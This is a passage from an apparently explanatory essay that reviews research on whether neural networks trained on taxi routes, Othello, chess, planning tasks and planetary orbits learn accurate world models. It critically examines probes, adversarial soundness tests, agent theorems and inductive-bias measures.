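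The last test forced detours by replacing the network's turn, with a fixed probability at each step, with a random legal one that left a route to the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Network | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
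| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Quanta Magazine seems to have described this experiment as blocking 1% of the streets, although the researchers replaced turns rather than closing streets. The two networks trained on efficient routes perform very poorly under this test, but the random-walk network still performs well even when half its turns are replaced, which nobody would have expected from its compression score of 0.50.

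### Othello and logic puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the first network still completed 97% of games legally, and the second only 5%. These results agree with the evidence from inside the networks, since probes made more errors on the championship network and edits to its internal board representation worked poorly.

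The 0.98 is strong evidence, but mostly that the network treats the same opening moves alike when they are played in different orders. To find two sequences that lead to the same board, the researchers played 1,000 random games and looked for boards that occurred in more than one. Othello positions rarely recur after the first few moves, so most of the matches came from openings.

A third experiment gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 0.21. According to the paper's text, no model scored above 40%, but its table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights.

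### What a low score can mean

The scores depend on the threshold for accepting a move. Vafa and colleagues repeated the Manhattan tests with other thresholds, on a smaller sample. These are the results for the random-walk network:

| Threshold ε | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
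| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that the network is incoherent at every threshold. No row of the table is perfect, which rules out exact recovery. But the scores are quite high at a threshold of 0.01%, so it seems fairer to call the network's model approximately accurate, with some serious gaps. The conclusion is better supported for the two networks trained on efficient routes, whose recall is at most 0.34 at these thresholds.

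A low recall may also reflect the training data. If a network is trained on shortest paths, its data contains no legal turns that lead away from the destination. A network that predicted this data perfectly would give such turns a probability of zero, and so would fail a test that requires it to accept every legal turn, however good its map was. Training on shortest paths wouldn't explain a failure on compression in the same way, because the shortest way to finish a journey depends only on the current intersection and the destination. A perfect predictor of shortest paths should therefore treat two routes to the same point alike, at least if both could be the start of a shortest path.

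Another objection is that the scores are based on outputs, and a network may represent the world correctly but use the representation badly. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) supports this with tests of a Manhattan network. The researchers kept pairs of initial routes fixed and lengthened the continuations by moving the destination farther away. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, yet in 99.8% of conditions the correct shared intersection could still be decoded after both initial routes. The network had therefore usually represented the two routes as ending in the same place, and lost track of its position later in the ride. A partial remedy for these failures raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

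This also suggests another explanation for the strange maps. If a network has the right map but represents its position incorrectly, it will follow real streets from the wrong intersection. The reconstruction algorithm would turn such a mistake into a false street, perhaps one that crosses half a neighbourhood. The control with corrupted turns doesn't test this possibility, because it changes single turns and leaves the rest of the route unchanged.

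A network that loses track of the current intersection on some legal routes has not recovered the automaton, because that requires correct tracking on every legal route. The network could still encode the current intersection after ordinary routes, so whether the error counts as a failure of the world model depends on the claim.

Other researchers have changed the networks or the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses 48 layers, compared with 12 in the smaller of the original designs, because extra depth helps transformers track states. It also chooses its test routes so that errors are less likely to come from difficulty with long-range planning. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression when networks learn to predict several turns at once. However, its detour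 test replaces only 1% of turns, and the original random-walk network already handled that rate almost perfectly.

Even perfect scores for compression and distinction can't show whether a network has a single representation of the state, because a program with a large enough table of legal continuations would also achieve them.

### Adversarial games of chess

Balogh and Jelasity avoid a threshold by testing a weaker property, soundness. A network is sound if, after every legal sequence, the move it chooses is legal, even if it would never choose some of the other legal moves. They focus on soundness partly because E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that it is impossible in general to learn an automaton's full set of legal sequences from examples alone, but learning to produce only legal sequences is possible in theory under reasonable assumptions.

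One counterexample disproves soundness, so the test uses opponents that search for one. Each opponent plays White from 1,000 openings and makes only legal moves. The strongest picks the move that makes the network give the highest probability to a single illegal reply. The table shows how often five opponents succeeded against two networks trained to predict the next item. In ordinary test games, about 99.9% of each network's moves were legal.

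| How the opponent chooses its moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 67% | 11% |
| The network's most probable move | 17% | 29% |
| The network's least probable legal move | 52% | 7% |
| The move that most increases a board probe's error | 54% | 6% |
| The move that makes an illegal reply most probable | 97% | about 38% |

The method in the third row uses the same idea as the harsher Manhattan detours, and it did no better than random moves. A network can therefore handle many detours and still fail easily under a targeted search.

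The network trained on human games looks fairly robust, partly because its own moves tend to lead to positions like those in its training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started games with 60 random legal moves, the strongest opponent's success rate rose to 86%.

These figures overstate how often the networks broke the rules of movement, because an opponent also succeeds if the network declares the game over too early. Against the network trained on random games, the strongest opponent succeeded in 97% of games but forced an illegal move in only 45%, and the rest of its successes were false endings. Against the network trained on human games, the opponent in the second row succeeded in 29% of games but forced an illegal move in only 3%. About 70% of the human training games stop before checkmate or a draw under the rules, usually because someone resigns. A network that learned to end games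 early in this way would fail the test even if it tracked the board correctly.

Many of the networks also became very unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't represent the board independently of the game's length. The cause may be more ordinary, because GPT-2-type networks like theirs learn a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and training never adjusts the vectors for positions it doesn't reach.

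For some networks in the same study, the researchers trained a linear probe together with the network, so that the training rewarded an easily readable board. With the larger data sets, these probes got at least 99.9% of squares right, but the networks were hardly any sounder. The opponent that tried to mislead the probe sometimes provoked illegal moves, but in networks trained on the larger data sets, only 2% to 19% of those moves would have been legal on the board that the probe reported. Usually the probe reported the right board or something close to it, and the network still made an illegal move.

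Balogh and Jelasity also measured which changes to the last layer's activations would most affect the probe and which would most affect the next move. They found that the two directions were almost perpendicular and concluded that the probe and the move prediction rely on separate parts of the activations. This is good evidence about the last layer but much weaker evidence about earlier layers, where a network might use information about the board to choose its move and then carry forward an unused copy. Two unrelated directions among 768 activations would also be nearly perpendicular by chance. Karvonen's successful edits to a chess network are therefore compatible with these results.

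### Planners with good probes and poor outputs

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) ran probes and output tests on the same language models. They trained Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion weights, to write plans for two standard problems: building a given stack by moving one block at a time (Blocksworld) and delivering packages by plane (Logistics). Some models learned from near-optimal plans, some from random walks, and others from random walks that never return to an earlier state, which explore more of the possible states.

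The researchers stopped each finished plan at a random step, listed every possible next action and had the model process each one. A linear probe on the activations separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly in every model. They then checked whether the model's own probabilities ranked every valid action above every invalid one. The table gives the results for Blocksworld. The second column covers new problems with three to five blocks, as in training, and the last two cover larger problems.

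| Training plans | Valid plans | All valid actions ranked first | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Valid plans, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 58% |
| Random walks without repeats | 99% | 36% | 53% | 4% |
| Near-optimal | 100% | 9% | 59% | 10% |

The model trained on near-optimal plans wrote perfect plans and had excellent probe scores, but its probabilities almost never separated valid from invalid actions. Like the model trained on shortest paths in Manhattan, it was not trained to assign a high probability to valid actions that don't help reach the goal.

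The comparison is slightly uneven because the probe uses activations from after the model has processed the proposed action, while the probabilities are assigned beforehand. Detecting an invalid action may be easier than avoiding giving it too much probability in advance. The probe result therefore supports only the claim that the models encode whether an action is valid.

Probes for individual facts about the state varied in accuracy. In models trained on random walks, a probe detected with perfect accuracy whether the robot arm was empty, but was much less accurate at detecting which block was on which. Emami and colleagues conclude that the models have recovered only part of the world model.

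The last two columns add a complication. The random-walk model ranked actions best but reached no goals with six blocks. It may have learned the rules but not how to plan, since it still wrote more valid plans than the other models with ten blocks. However, it had trained on plans of two to five steps, and it may have written more valid plans because it kept them short, which left fewer chances for a mistake. On these larger problems, its probabilities also separated valid from invalid actions less well, although the probe scores stayed high.

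### What an agent's choices can prove

The results so far suggest that success at one task is weak evidence of a world model. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a theorem about agents that pursue goals to show that success at a wide enough range of tasks can prove that a world model exists.

The agent acts in a world with finitely many states, and it can always see the current one. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. Someone gives the agent a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the door, then have it open next", or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. The theorem states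 that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

In the proof, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Suppose a robot's push opens a door with probability 0.7, and the door closes again after each push. The robot can either press a red button and then try to open the door in at most k of ten pushes, or press a blue button and then try to open it in more than k. It should choose the more likely outcome. If k is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 65%, so the robot should press the blue button. If k is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 62%, so it should press the red one. The switch from blue to red at k = 7 shows that the door typically opens in 7 of ten pushes, so we can estimate the probability as 0.7 without seeing any pushes. A less capable agent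 may switch at the wrong value of k, which is why the bound grows with δ.

For a probability of 0.5, an agent with δ = 0 and n = 101 gives an error of at most 0.07. If the true probability is 0.001, the bound is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so even a very capable agent might not represent such a rare event at all. In a deterministic world, every probability is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero, so an agent that met these conditions in Manhattan would have the exact street map. The taxi networks don't meet them, since the only goals they accept are destinations.

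Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. Even if the agent is optimal for all of these goals, its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the world's rules, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. The theorem would also apply to an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and history. If an agent has a good model but plans badly, the method may fail to recover the model from its choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might succeed in such a case.

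Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below ½. This method of proof requires the limit because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two buttons would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives an approximate model from agents that perform well on average, without requiring success at every goal.

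Cifuentes also covers agents that can't fully see the current state. Even if all states look identical to an agent, it must still know the probabilities to be optimal, because its goals refer to the true states. It has to judge which outcome is more likely without ever seeing which one occurred. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world.

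### Agents that succeed only at some goals

Few real agents do well at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that are less than optimal and choose their actions from the current state and goal alone. They prove that for any failure rate below 100%, such an agent will exceed it on some sufficiently long goal, because small weaknesses accumulate. If an agent does 1% worse than the best agent at one step and has to repeat that step 100 times, it will succeed only 37% as often (0.99¹⁰⁰).

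They therefore ask what success at a limited set of goals can establish. For each transition from a state and action to a next state, they construct goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition's probability P and on no other. If the agent has a failure rate of δ < ½ on these goals, its choices give an estimate of P with an error of at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

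With P = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.008, compared with 0.071 for the earlier theorem's bound. However, the procedure for deciding which transitions to certify requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it. Researchers can therefore use it to audit an agent in a world they already understand, but not to discover the rules of an unfamiliar one.

Lu and colleagues tried the method in a maze with 625 states. When a key and a door were at certified transitions, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When the task depended on transitions that had failed certification, the agent often went in loops. They had built the agent to plan with an explicit but incomplete model, so the experiment shows that the method can find the accurate parts of a model known to exist. It doesn't test whether other kinds of agent develop one.

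An agent's success at some goals can leave open how it models the rest of the world. A taxi driver who only has to reach places in the north of a city, and never needs to pass through the south, can drive well with any map of the south. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a different world in which the same behaviour would count as good. At least one probability in that world differs from the true one by more than a calculable amount. An observer who sees only the agent's choices therefore can't tell whether it has a wrong model of the world or has the right one and plans badly.

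## Testing what a network assumes when it learns a new task

One way around this difficulty is to teach a trained network a new task from a few examples and look at how it answers the remaining cases. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) take this approach. Three of these researchers had also worked on the Manhattan tests.

A few examples don't determine the answers for other inputs, so every learning method has to favour some ways of generalising over others. This preference is its inductive bias. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method does better than another when we average over every rule that could have produced the data. A method that is better at learning some rules must therefore be worse at learning others. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a model of the Othello board should favour rules whose answers depend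 on the board.

### Many small tasks

Their test, the inductive bias probe, works as follows when the answers are "yes" or "no":

1. Choose a world model, which here is a function φ that gives the state for each input. For Othello, φ turns a list of moves into a board.
2. Toss a coin for each state to decide its label. Take 100 inputs with their labels as a training set, D.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on D, which means continuing its training on the new examples.
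4. Record the copy's answers for other inputs.
5. Repeat this with new coin tosses, for 100 training sets in all.

Many of the recorded answers are neither right nor wrong, because the examples don't determine them. The probe therefore compares pairs of inputs. If m_D(x) is the answer for input x after fine-tuning on D, the two scores are

same-state score = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

different-state score = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

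The probabilities are taken over pairs of inputs and over training sets. Because of the coin tosses, even an ideal network gives two different boards the same answer about half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The two scores resemble the compression and distinction scores for sequences of moves, but they measure how a network learns.

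Suppose we toss a coin for each cell of the 4 × 4 grid. The quadrant system treats any two walks to the same cell alike, so its same-state score is perfect. Each cell shares its quadrant with 3 of the 15 other cells, so the system can't distinguish the cells in a fifth of the pairs. As with compression and distinction, neither score is enough on its own, since a system that always gives the same answer also has a perfect same-state score.

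A system that swaps neighbouring rows would pass both parts, because it still treats two walks alike if and only if they end in the same cell. Vafa and colleagues see this as an advantage over ordinary probes, whose results on Othello depended on whether researchers labelled discs by colour or by player.

When the answers are quantities, the probe measures how close two answers are. In the experiment on planets, this is

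Î(x, x′) = −E_D[(m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²]

where E_D is the average over training sets. Vafa and colleagues calculate the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state and learns the same tasks. If the network generalises as the oracle does, then plotting its values against the oracle's gives a straight line at 45 degrees.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits by a force between the planet and the Sun, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's force law.

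They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its R² was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between observations. Based on the published errors, guessing that a planet stays where it is would already give an R² of about 0.998, measured against the planet's average position. But the network's error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error of this guess, so it predicted very well.

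For the inductive bias probe, each new task was a linear function of a planet's relative position, its relative velocity and the two masses. The network did poorly, often giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

Part of this failure could be unavoidable, because a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a star. No network could work out the planet's mass from such a path. Vafa and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two bodies of similar mass and gave the network two labelled points from each orbit it had to complete, but the results were still poor.

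The choice of variables is harder to dismiss. If we know the star's mass, we can describe a planet's state by its position and velocity, or by the size, shape and orientation of its elliptical orbit and where the planet is on it. Each description determines the other, but a linear function of velocity is not a linear function of the ellipse's parameters. A network that encoded the ellipse might therefore do badly on these tasks even though it had all the information it needed. This is Miller's problem again. The results of the version of the probe for quantities depend on which of the equivalent descriptions the network encodes.

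Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict forces. When they fine-tuned it on 1% of the true force vectors along the orbits of the planets in our Solar System, it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula, to summarise its predictions. Five samples gave five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and none was Newton's law. Symbolic regression did give Newton's law in all five samples when applied to the predictions of an oracle that averaged the two most similar known states.

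They conclude that the network generalises as if it had a different law of gravity for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that its predictions don't follow Newton's law. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and each sample was 1,000 random points from the same test set. If no simple formula fits the network's predictions, the search may return a different bad formula each time. If m₁ is in solar masses, the first formula above hardly varies, because no planet in the main simulations was heavier than 0.001 solar masses.

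### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues applied the yes-or-no version of the probe to Othello, using a transformer and four networks that keep a running summary of past moves (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2). After training on ordinary games, every network's top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time. The table compares these networks with untrained copies that went through the same fine-tuning. The last column shows results for a separate task, judging whether the board has more black or white discs.

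| Network | Same-state score, untrained / trained | Different-state score, untrained / trained | Accuracy on disc majority, untrained / trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 / 0.632 | 0.990 / 0.797 | 75.5% / 79.2% |
| LSTM | 0.438 / 0.563 | 0.681 / 0.610 | 78.6% / 90.1% |
| Transformer | 0.708 / 0.703 | 0.843 / 0.624 | 75.4% / 95.6% |
| Mamba | 0.303 / 0.682 | 0.929 / 0.728 | 81.6% / 93.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 / 0.653 | 0.896 / 0.694 | 82.1% / 97.0% |

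Training on games barely changed the transformer's same-state score and lowered its different-state score. By these measures, the untrained transformer has the better inductive bias.

The untrained transformer may have a high same-state score because it comes close to ignoring the order of moves. Each move in Othello fills one square, so two lists of moves that lead to the same board must contain the same moves in a different order. A network that ignored order would therefore get a perfect same-state score without any information about which discs had flipped. An untrained transformer may approach this because its random layers mix the moves together. Order should matter more in networks that process moves one at a time, and the untrained versions of these did score lower. The test used ten-move openings that all consist of the same ten moves, so this shortcut can't distinguish complete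 openings, but the test also included their shorter beginnings, where the shortcut could still work.

The results on disc majority suggest the opposite. Training on games raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6%. It also helped every network on two similar tasks, one about the discs in each half of the board and one about the discs along its edges. These tasks require the colours of the discs, so the networks must have learned something from the games that helped them work out the colours.

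Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive bias scores also did better on these three tasks. They combine the two scores by dividing the same-state score by one minus the different-state score. They give the strength of the combined score's correlation with performance, but not its sign. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same strengths (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96), but all three are negative, so networks with a higher combined score tended to do worse. The correlations stay negative without the untrained RNN, which has a combined score of about 23, while no other network is above 5. These results provide no evidence that the combined score predicts how well a network will learn a useful new task.

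The scores also depend heavily on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer scored 0.862 for the same state and 0.363 for different states. With 500 examples, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. These changes are larger than the effect of training the transformer on games, so a score means little unless it is compared with that of an untrained network tested the same way.

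Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by the legal moves they allow, so different boards can fall in the same group. When they fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. They also computed the different-state score separately for pairs of boards that allow the same moves and pairs that don't. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first kind and 0.625 on the second, and all five networks scored higher on the second.

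Boards that allow the same moves probably resemble each other in other ways, so a network that generalised by overall similarity would also confuse them more often. The split scores don't include any for untrained networks, which would have helped test this explanation.

The current legal moves, like the quadrants on the grid, don't determine what comes next, so a network that plays legally must store more than those moves. The edits to Othello-GPT showed that its middle layers encode the board and that later layers use it. The legal moves are likely to be more prominent closer to the output. Fine-tuning on a few examples may rely on whatever is most prominent there, so a network could represent the board and still generalise by legal moves.

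### Kepler's variables and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on planets partly to how the original network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token. Every token starts with a random list of numbers, so before training, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as distant ones. In the trained network, a linear probe on these lists recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. Without accurate positions, a network can't compute distances or forces.

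This can't be the whole explanation, because the same network predicted positions very accurately. Its later layers may contain a better map than its input tokens do, or the map may not be linear, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

In smaller experiments on a point moving back and forth along a line, they found that the quality of the map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

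1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^1.33

Halving the number of bins therefore removes about 60% of the unexplained variance, and doubling the data removes about 55%. But with too few bins, the predicted positions become too coarse.

The other solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary, continuous numbers. Small errors then build up when the network predicts from its own predictions, and the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With the best amount of noise, networks that used continuous coordinates predicted orbits better than networks that used bins, at every training set size.

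They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's laws suggest that two should be nearly enough. For a short time step Δt and a planet at position r, with a fixed sun of mass M,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² × GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

The last term comes from the force. A network that can use many more positions could instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and the ellipse's parameters, and reported the best layer for each.

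| Past positions available | R² for ellipse parameters | R² for force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

The Keplerian network shows how a model can be exactly right and still leave out something a researcher cares about. In these simulations a single planet orbits a fixed sun, so each orbit is an exact ellipse. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. A network that recovered each ellipse and the planet's timing perfectly would get every position in these simulations right without representing force. Whether this counts as exact recovery depends on whether the list of states includes forces. On Freeborn's account, understanding is always of some property, so a network could understand where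 planets go without understanding the force that pulls them.

A probe score of about 0.9 is weak evidence that a network uses a theory, because each network reached roughly this level for the variables of the theory it supposedly doesn't use. Such a score leaves a typical error about a third as large as the quantity's normal spread. A researcher who probed only for force would have recovered it fairly well from both networks, and the same is true of ellipses.

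This is not surprising, because the two sets of variables contain much of the same information. If a planet is at distance r and moves at speed v, half the length of its ellipse, a, is given by

1/a = 2/r − v²/(GM)

and the pull on each unit of its mass is GM/r². Two successive positions are enough to work out both, so a linear probe measures how easily a weighted sum of activations can recover each quantity.

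Even the score of 0.999 doesn't show that the network uses force. In this simulation, the force depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives directly. A linear probe might easily find the force even in an untrained network with random layers, but Liu and colleagues don't report scores for such networks.

The equation for the next position suggests another rival explanation. Rearranged, it gives the force as approximately a linear function of the two latest positions and the next one. So a linear probe could find an approximate force in any network that keeps the two positions and predicts the next one accurately, however it makes the prediction. Researchers would have to edit the variables to find out which ones the networks use, and Liu and colleagues did not do this.

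The networks that could use more past positions also made smaller errors in long predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. An error in one of two positions can badly distort the estimated velocity, while fitting an ellipse to many positions averages the errors out. The Keplerian model is therefore better for forecasting ordinary orbits. Newton's law would help more if, for example, a second planet passed close by, because the orbit would no longer be an exact ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to cope better with such unfamiliar situations, but present this as speculation and did not test it.

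### What fine-tuning can erase or teach

If a network does badly after fine-tuning, it may have lacked the relevant model from the start, or fine-tuning may have failed to use the model or even damaged it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that the result on forces came from fine-tuning damaging the model. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the frozen network. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true forces on 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions.

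| Method | Correlation with true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

In the fine-tuning data, every star had the same mass and the forces covered a narrow range. Internò and colleagues suggest that the network could fit these data without keeping track of speed and distance. Consistent with this, the units that changed most during fine-tuning became less correlated with both quantities, by about 0.15. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, so the predicted direction of the pull was roughly backwards.

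The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the probe seems to have learned from 10,000 trajectories with varied stars, while the fine-tuned network learned from the narrow data. Part of the gap may be due to this difference in training data. The orbit results also don't include a frozen untrained network. A probe on the raw input is a weak substitute, because force is not a linear function of position.

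Internò and colleagues also say they recovered Newton's law from the probe's predictions, but this overstates the result. Their best formula was 0.1/r² plus a sine term. One of the simpler candidates was 1/(1/r + 1.16), in which the force grows with distance. The probe also did badly on Venus, with a correlation of only about 0.4. So the frozen network probably encodes a good deal about force, but the results fall short of recovering the law exactly.

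Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that were poor at predicting how a simulated supernova develops. Linear probes on the frozen networks could barely predict the gas's internal energy, with correlations of at most about 0.2. After the whole network was fine-tuned, the correlation was 0.71, presumably because the network learned about energy during fine-tuning. A good result after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the original network had the relevant model, unless an untrained network does much worse under the same conditions.

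Vafa and colleagues could reply that they test how a network learns, not what a frozen network encodes, because people mostly use such networks by adapting them to new tasks. If a network encodes force but loses that information as soon as it learns from a few examples, the information is of little use to someone who adapts the network that way. Both results on orbits could then be correct, because the activations could encode force even if a particular training procedure doesn't preserve it.

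Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, show how far apart these two things can be. They analyse a very simple network with two layers, in which the effect of each input feature depends on products of one weight from each layer. After the first round of training, they replace the second layer's weights with new ones of size γ. Suppose training began with tiny, balanced weights and gave a feature the coefficient b. How readily fine-tuning then uses that feature depends on the quantity

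2|b| + γ²

If γ is 0.1, this value is 2.01 for a feature with b = 1 and 0.01 for a feature that the first task didn't need, so fine-tuning strongly favors the familiar feature. If γ is 10, the values are 102 and 100, and the bias almost disappears. The network has learned the first task perfectly and has the same first layer in both cases, but a researcher who looked only at fine-tuning would find a strong inductive bias in the first case and almost none in the second.

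The scale of the weights also matters in real networks, though they are much more complicated. Anguita and colleagues trained an image classifier on 98 categories and fine-tuned it on two others. Rescaling its weights before training, or its output layer afterwards, changed how well it learned the new categories. A poor result on an inductive bias probe could therefore reflect how researchers set up the fine-tuning. They could check this by repeating the probe with several scales for the new output weights.

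The initial training also affects the result. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about the same size as the original, again with 7,000 bins per coordinate. They then fine-tuned all of each network's weights on 25 force labels per orbit. They compared the directions of the predicted and true forces using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. A network initially trained only to predict the next token averaged 0.337 over 16 combinations of planet and time step.

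The average rose to 0.544 for a network that used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own activations for a planet would change as the planet moved. This second objective included no information about forces. The improvement shows that fine-tuning the whole network doesn't always destroy what is useful for predicting force, and that better results are possible with bins. It doesn't show whether the better network already represented force or had become easier to teach. The force results for this network also come from a single round of original training, so they could partly be due to chance.

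Christou and colleagues also found that more accurate forecasts don't always follow the laws of physics more closely. An orbit's angular momentum should stay constant, so they measured how much it drifted in each predicted orbit. Adding the second objective to the network with relative positions reduced its average squared error in position from 0.203 to 0.140, but increased the drift from 0.45 to 0.73.
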